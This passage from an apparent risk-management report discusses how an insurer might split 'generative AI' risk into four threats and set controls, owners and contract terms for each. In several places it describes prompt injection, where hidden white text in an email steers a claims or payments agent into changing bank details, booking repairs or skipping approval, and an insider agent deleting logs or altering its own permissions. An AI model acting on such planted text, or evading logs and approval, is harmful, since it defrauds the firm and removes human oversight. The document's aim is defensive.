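| Prompt injection | £0.9 million | £0.9 million |
| Insider agent | £0.7 million | £0.7 million |
| Leakage | £0.4 million | £0.2 million |
| Total | £4.0 million | £3.8 million |

The ban saves £0.2 million, or 5% of the total, but it could look far better on the merged register. If the insurer measures only how often staff paste confidential text into chatbots, and that number halves, a manager could report in good faith that "AI risk" has halved.

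A control cuts total losses by the sum of s × r over the four threats, where s is a threat's share of the losses and r is the fraction of that threat's losses the control prevents. Leakage has a share of 0.1 and the ban prevents half of it, so the ban cuts the total by 5% (a perfect ban would cut it by only 10%). A call-back rule that prevented a quarter of the losses from attackers' AI would save £0.5 million, two and a half times as much as the ban.

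Real estimates would be much less certain than these. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) analysed a commercial database of cyber losses from 2008 to 2021. The 203 losses from phishing, spoofing and social engineering averaged $8.11 million, but the median was $0.54 million, so a few very large losses account for most of the average. The paper also notes that the statistical models that fit cyber losses often have no finite mean, in which case an "expected yearly loss" is not strictly defined.

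The insurer should therefore use ranges and see whether the decision changes. If attackers' use of AI cost the insurer anywhere from £0.5 million to £6 million a year and the other figures stayed the same, the ban would cut the total by between 2.5% and 8%. For the ban to cut it by a quarter, leakage would have to cost £3.6 million, nine times the estimate. The exact figures are doubtful, but the ban would do little to reduce the total unless leakage costs much more than the insurer thinks.

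### Controls against threats

The ratings in the next table are judgements, and a firm with different systems might change some of them.

| Control | AI as attacker's tool | Leakage | Prompt injection | Insider agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ban | None | Strong on company devices | None for approved assistants | None for approved agents |
| DLP | Partial, if an intruder copies data out | Strong for text it recognises | Partial, for stolen data but not false records | Partial, if tuned to agents |
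| Input filters on the AI | None | None | Partial | None |
| Least privilege | Partial, by limiting what a stolen password opens | Partial, by keeping assistants out of files | Strong | Strong |
| Action limits | Little | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Human approval | Partial, for payments | Little | Strong, if the approver has other evidence | Strong, if the approver has other evidence |
| Logging | Helps detection | Helps detection | Helps detection | Helps detection |
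| Patching | Strong against software flaws | Little | Partial | Partial |
| Call-back checks on payments | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |

Bans and input filters each address only one threat. Least privilege and logging help with all four, though logging mostly shortens incidents rather than preventing them. An action limit, such as a cap on what the payments agent can approve, works against both prompt injection and insider agents.

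Call-back checks are the obvious defence against a cloned voice, but they would also catch a claims assistant that mixed up two garages' bank accounts or changed a garage's account because of a stranger's email. They would not have caught the claimant with the dented door, because he would have confirmed his own new account number.

A shared control still needs different settings for each threat. Since data loss prevention (DLP) software on staff laptops can miss what an agent sends from a server, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend DLP controls tuned to agents' behaviour. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead. That rule would have saved the firewall logs in their scenario, whether the request came from a malicious employee, planted text or the agent itself.

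Organisations can easily weaken human approval without noticing. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the payments agent chose which claims to show to a person, white text that fooled the agent could also cause it to skip approval.

### Owners and launches

The single register line probably belongs to the head of IT, who can block websites but can't make finance clerks phone a garage. A threat's owner needs the authority to change its precondition, so the split register assigns prompt injection to the head of claims, who decides what the claims assistant is for and may be the only person who can agree that it should do less.

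One drawback is that the head of claims may know very little about security. NIST treats poor knowledge or training among the people in charge of a risk as a significant risk in itself. But it also allows a risk owner to work with a risk manager who monitors the chosen response, so the security team could run the tests while the head of claims remained accountable.

Suppose the insurer now wants the claims assistant to book repairs. Under the single line, someone would check that staff have read the acceptable-use policy and that the DLP software is running. Under the split register, the data protection officer would ask what the assistant sends to the garage. The head of claims would have testers try to use hidden text to make the assistant book a repair, and the head of technology would check whether it could book the same repair forty times. The head of security would have less to do,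 but might ask how a new garage gets onto the approved list. The launch should wait if any of these checks fails, because passing the leakage check doesn't prevent a fraudulent repair.

The insurer could also launch the assistant with limited access and autonomy, as the agencies recommend, then expand them if continuous evaluation supports it and reduce them after failures. The agencies suggest rating each action by its likely impact and how easy it is to reverse. A booking is fairly easy to cancel, so the assistant could draft bookings for staff to confirm and later make small ones alone. A bank transfer is much harder to reverse and should probably stay with a person for longer.

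### Model contract terms

Standard questionnaires and clauses cover data better than they cover agents, so the insurer may have to write some terms itself. The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer. No court has tested it, and the time limits are only examples.

| Threat | Contract with | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI as attacker's tool | Garages and other payees | "Neither party will act on new bank details until it has confirmed them by calling a number it already held." |
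| AI as attacker's tool | Software suppliers | "The supplier will tell the customer about a critical flaw within 24 hours of confirming it, and will provide a fix or a temporary protection within seven days." |
| Leakage | AI suppliers | "The supplier will not train or improve any model with the customer's prompts, files, outputs, feedback or usage records. It will delete them within 30 days and name every other company that receives them." |
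| Prompt injection | AI suppliers | "The supplier will list every route by which outside text can reach the model. The customer may switch off each tool separately, through software that the model cannot override, and may test the product with planted instructions." |
| Insider agent | AI suppliers | "Each agent will use its own account and will be unable to change its own permissions or logs. The supplier will provide a control that stops the agent within one minute." |

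Terms about attackers' use of AI mostly belong in contracts that don't involve AI. A purchasing team that adds AI terms only when it buys AI would never offer the first of these terms to a garage. That term also binds the garage, which could lose money if a thief posed as the insurer.

The injection and insider terms help only if the insurer uses them. For example, a stop control is little help at the weekend if the only person who knows about it works Monday to Friday.

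### When to leave AI out

If an organisation can't treat an unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost, NIST says it must avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the system. NIST expects this to be rare. Separate lines help here because they show which system causes which loss.

Suppose the payments agent saves the insurer £0.2 million a year in staff time but accounts for £0.5 million of the expected losses from injection and insider agents. Tighter limits would cut those losses to £0.3 million. On these invented figures, the agent would still cost more than it saves, so the insurer should switch it off. The insurer could replace it with an ordinary program that pays a small claim only when an approved garage's invoice matches an estimate that staff have already accepted. Nobody can persuade such a program to make an exception, but it will still pay if the estimate is false.

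The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs to exist before automating it. Taken literally, the restriction on tasks would also rule out the claims assistant, because claimants send it medical reports. The agencies wrote for government and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary industry, and a motor insurer might reasonably accept more risk than a power station, but it should make that decision openly and have the head of claims sign it.

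Giving up AI altogether would save at most £2.0 million of the £4.0 million, and less if the insurer's suppliers kept using AI on its data. The other half comes from attackers, who would carry on as before. A board that saw only "Generative AI: high" could easily expect giving up AI to bring the risk close to zero.

### What research there is

No published study appears to have compared the results of merged and separate threat models, for example by giving similar firms one template or the other and counting their losses a year later. The case for separating the threats therefore rests mainly on reasoning about causes and controls, with some support from research on related questions.

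It helps that people can apply labels based on causes fairly consistently. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, 20 volunteers with backgrounds in security or agent development sorted 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers, six by where the risk entered the system and five by its effect. Agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects.

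The volunteers rated the effect categories as clearer and more distinct, so the labels that feel easier to use may not be the more consistent ones. But an entry point isn't quite the same as a cause, and a tidy written scenario is much easier to sort than a half-understood incident. Claims managers might also agree less often than security specialists.

Malavasi and colleagues found less encouraging results when they tested whether sorting past cyber losses by type helps predict future ones. They compared seven classifications with a model that ignored types and another that assigned them at random. The classifications mostly failed to improve forecasts of how large losses would be. The researchers concluded that types do help predict how often losses happen, but in their yearly tests against the model without types, the difference was statistically significant in only four of nine years.

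None of those classifications uses the four threats, and most of the data predate the use of generative AI in offices. Even so, the insurer shouldn't expect four lines to give it more accurate loss estimates than one. Malavasi and colleagues still consider risk types valuable for identifying threats and choosing how to reduce them, and those are the purposes of the split register.

*SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a loose analogy from coding agents. Written security rules of a fixed length let through 43.6% of attacks when they covered every class of threat, compared with 14.5% when they covered one class known in advance. The broad rules also gave some protection against a class they did not cover, which is a fair argument for keeping some general controls.

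### The costs of separation

Reviewing four lines instead of one takes more work. If each line needs an hour's review every quarter, the insurer spends 16 hours a year on reviews instead of four, not counting any tests. A large insurer can easily do this, but a firm of ten people with no security staff may not do it at all. A short list is more useful to such a firm if a better one would go unread. The developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted clear ownership as well as templates before they would adopt a new method, and a small firm may have only one person who could take ownership.

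A real attack can also span several lines of the register. A criminal might use a chatbot to write a phishing email, hide instructions for an AI assistant in it, and steal data that the assistant should never have been able to open. The three risk owners could each record the whole loss, or each leave it to the others. The kill chain describes such an attack better than a register does. As with the Hugging Face intrusion, recording the event once avoids double counting. Here it belongs under the cause that set off the harm, with links to the other lines. Some cases will remain arguable, and "cause not yet known" should be an acceptable entry.

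The most serious objection is that separate labels create gaps between teams. Under the single line, one person was responsible for AI and couldn't easily pass a problem to somebody else. After the split, the head of claims might assume that the payments agent checks whatever the claims assistant writes, while the head of technology might assume that the claim record is already reliable. Each could pass every test on their own line while white text moved from one system to the other. To prevent this, one test has to run from a stranger's email to a payment, and one person has to be responsible for the result.

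A less obvious problem is that people's probability estimates lean towards equal shares for whatever categories they are given, as *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found in five studies. People seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

In the invented example, equal shares would be £1.0 million for each threat. If the insurer's managers moved only halfway from there to the correct figures, they would put leakage at £0.7 million and attackers' AI at £1.5 million. The chatbot ban would then seem to cut the total by almost 9%, when the true figure is 5%.

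Splitting AI into separate threats can also make AI as a whole look bigger. In a register that lists fraud, data breach, supplier failure and AI, AI has one line in four. If AI is split into four threats, it has four lines in seven, and a committee that divided its budget evenly between the lines would raise AI's share from 25% to 57% without learning anything new. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that grouping affects how people divide money among beneficiaries, though the effect was weaker for people with relevant experience.

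The size of this effect is uncertain. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four related experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. One question was how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of next week. Depending on the wording, people may consider two possible outcomes or seven. Most of the results held up but were weaker, and the results of the experiment in which people chose between options instead of giving a probability were not consistently supported. The insurer can guard against the effect by agreeing on a total for AI before dividing it, and by asking fraud claims handlers, who have seen real losses, to estimate the fraud figures.

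### Separate causes, shared controls

These objections mostly apply to running four separate programmes, which the insurer doesn't need. It can keep four register entries with different causes, owners and tests, and manage the risks with one set of controls under one security programme. NIST's register template has a category field for grouping entries under a common theme. The board can still ask for a figure for AI as a whole, and the four entries show what it contains.

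Sharing controls can save money as well as being convenient. Suppose a least-privilege project for the insurer's agents costs £0.3 million a year and prevents 30% of the losses from both injection and insider agents. It saves the head of claims £0.27 million and the head of technology £0.21 million. Each would reject the project if paying for it alone, even though it saves £0.48 million in total. A single budget for shared controls avoids rejecting worthwhile projects in this way, provided someone adds up the savings across all four lines.

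The compromise also works fairly well against the criminal who uses a chatbot, planted text and an open folder in one attack. The security team runs the controls on every line, so it can follow the attack from start to finish, and each owner still has a separate precondition to fix afterwards. The compromise does less to close the gap between the claims assistant and the payments agent. Shared controls don't guarantee that anyone checks the handover, so the insurer still needs the test from email to payment and a person who owns it.

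A shared control can also fail against several threats at once. If one system enforces the permissions of every agent and an administrator sets it up wrongly, the injection and insider risks both increase, although the register lists them separately. The insurer should list each shared control once, with the register lines that depend on it, and review all of those lines' ratings when the control fails a test.

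For a small firm, the compromise can fit on one page. An insurance broker with ten staff, a business chatbot account and no agents could make the office manager responsible for every line. The insider-agent line would read "none yet, review before buying one". The broker's email program may already have an assistant that summarises incoming messages, so for the injection line the manager would only have to decide whether to switch that feature off or make sure it can't send or change anything. The line on attackers' AI might need only a call-back rule and automatic updates. NIST advises organisations new to this to start with a limited number of top risks, and to deal with urgent ones without waiting for a finished register. If the broker's clerks currently change bank details after a phone call, the office manager can introduce the call-back rule that afternoon and fill in the rest of the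 page later.
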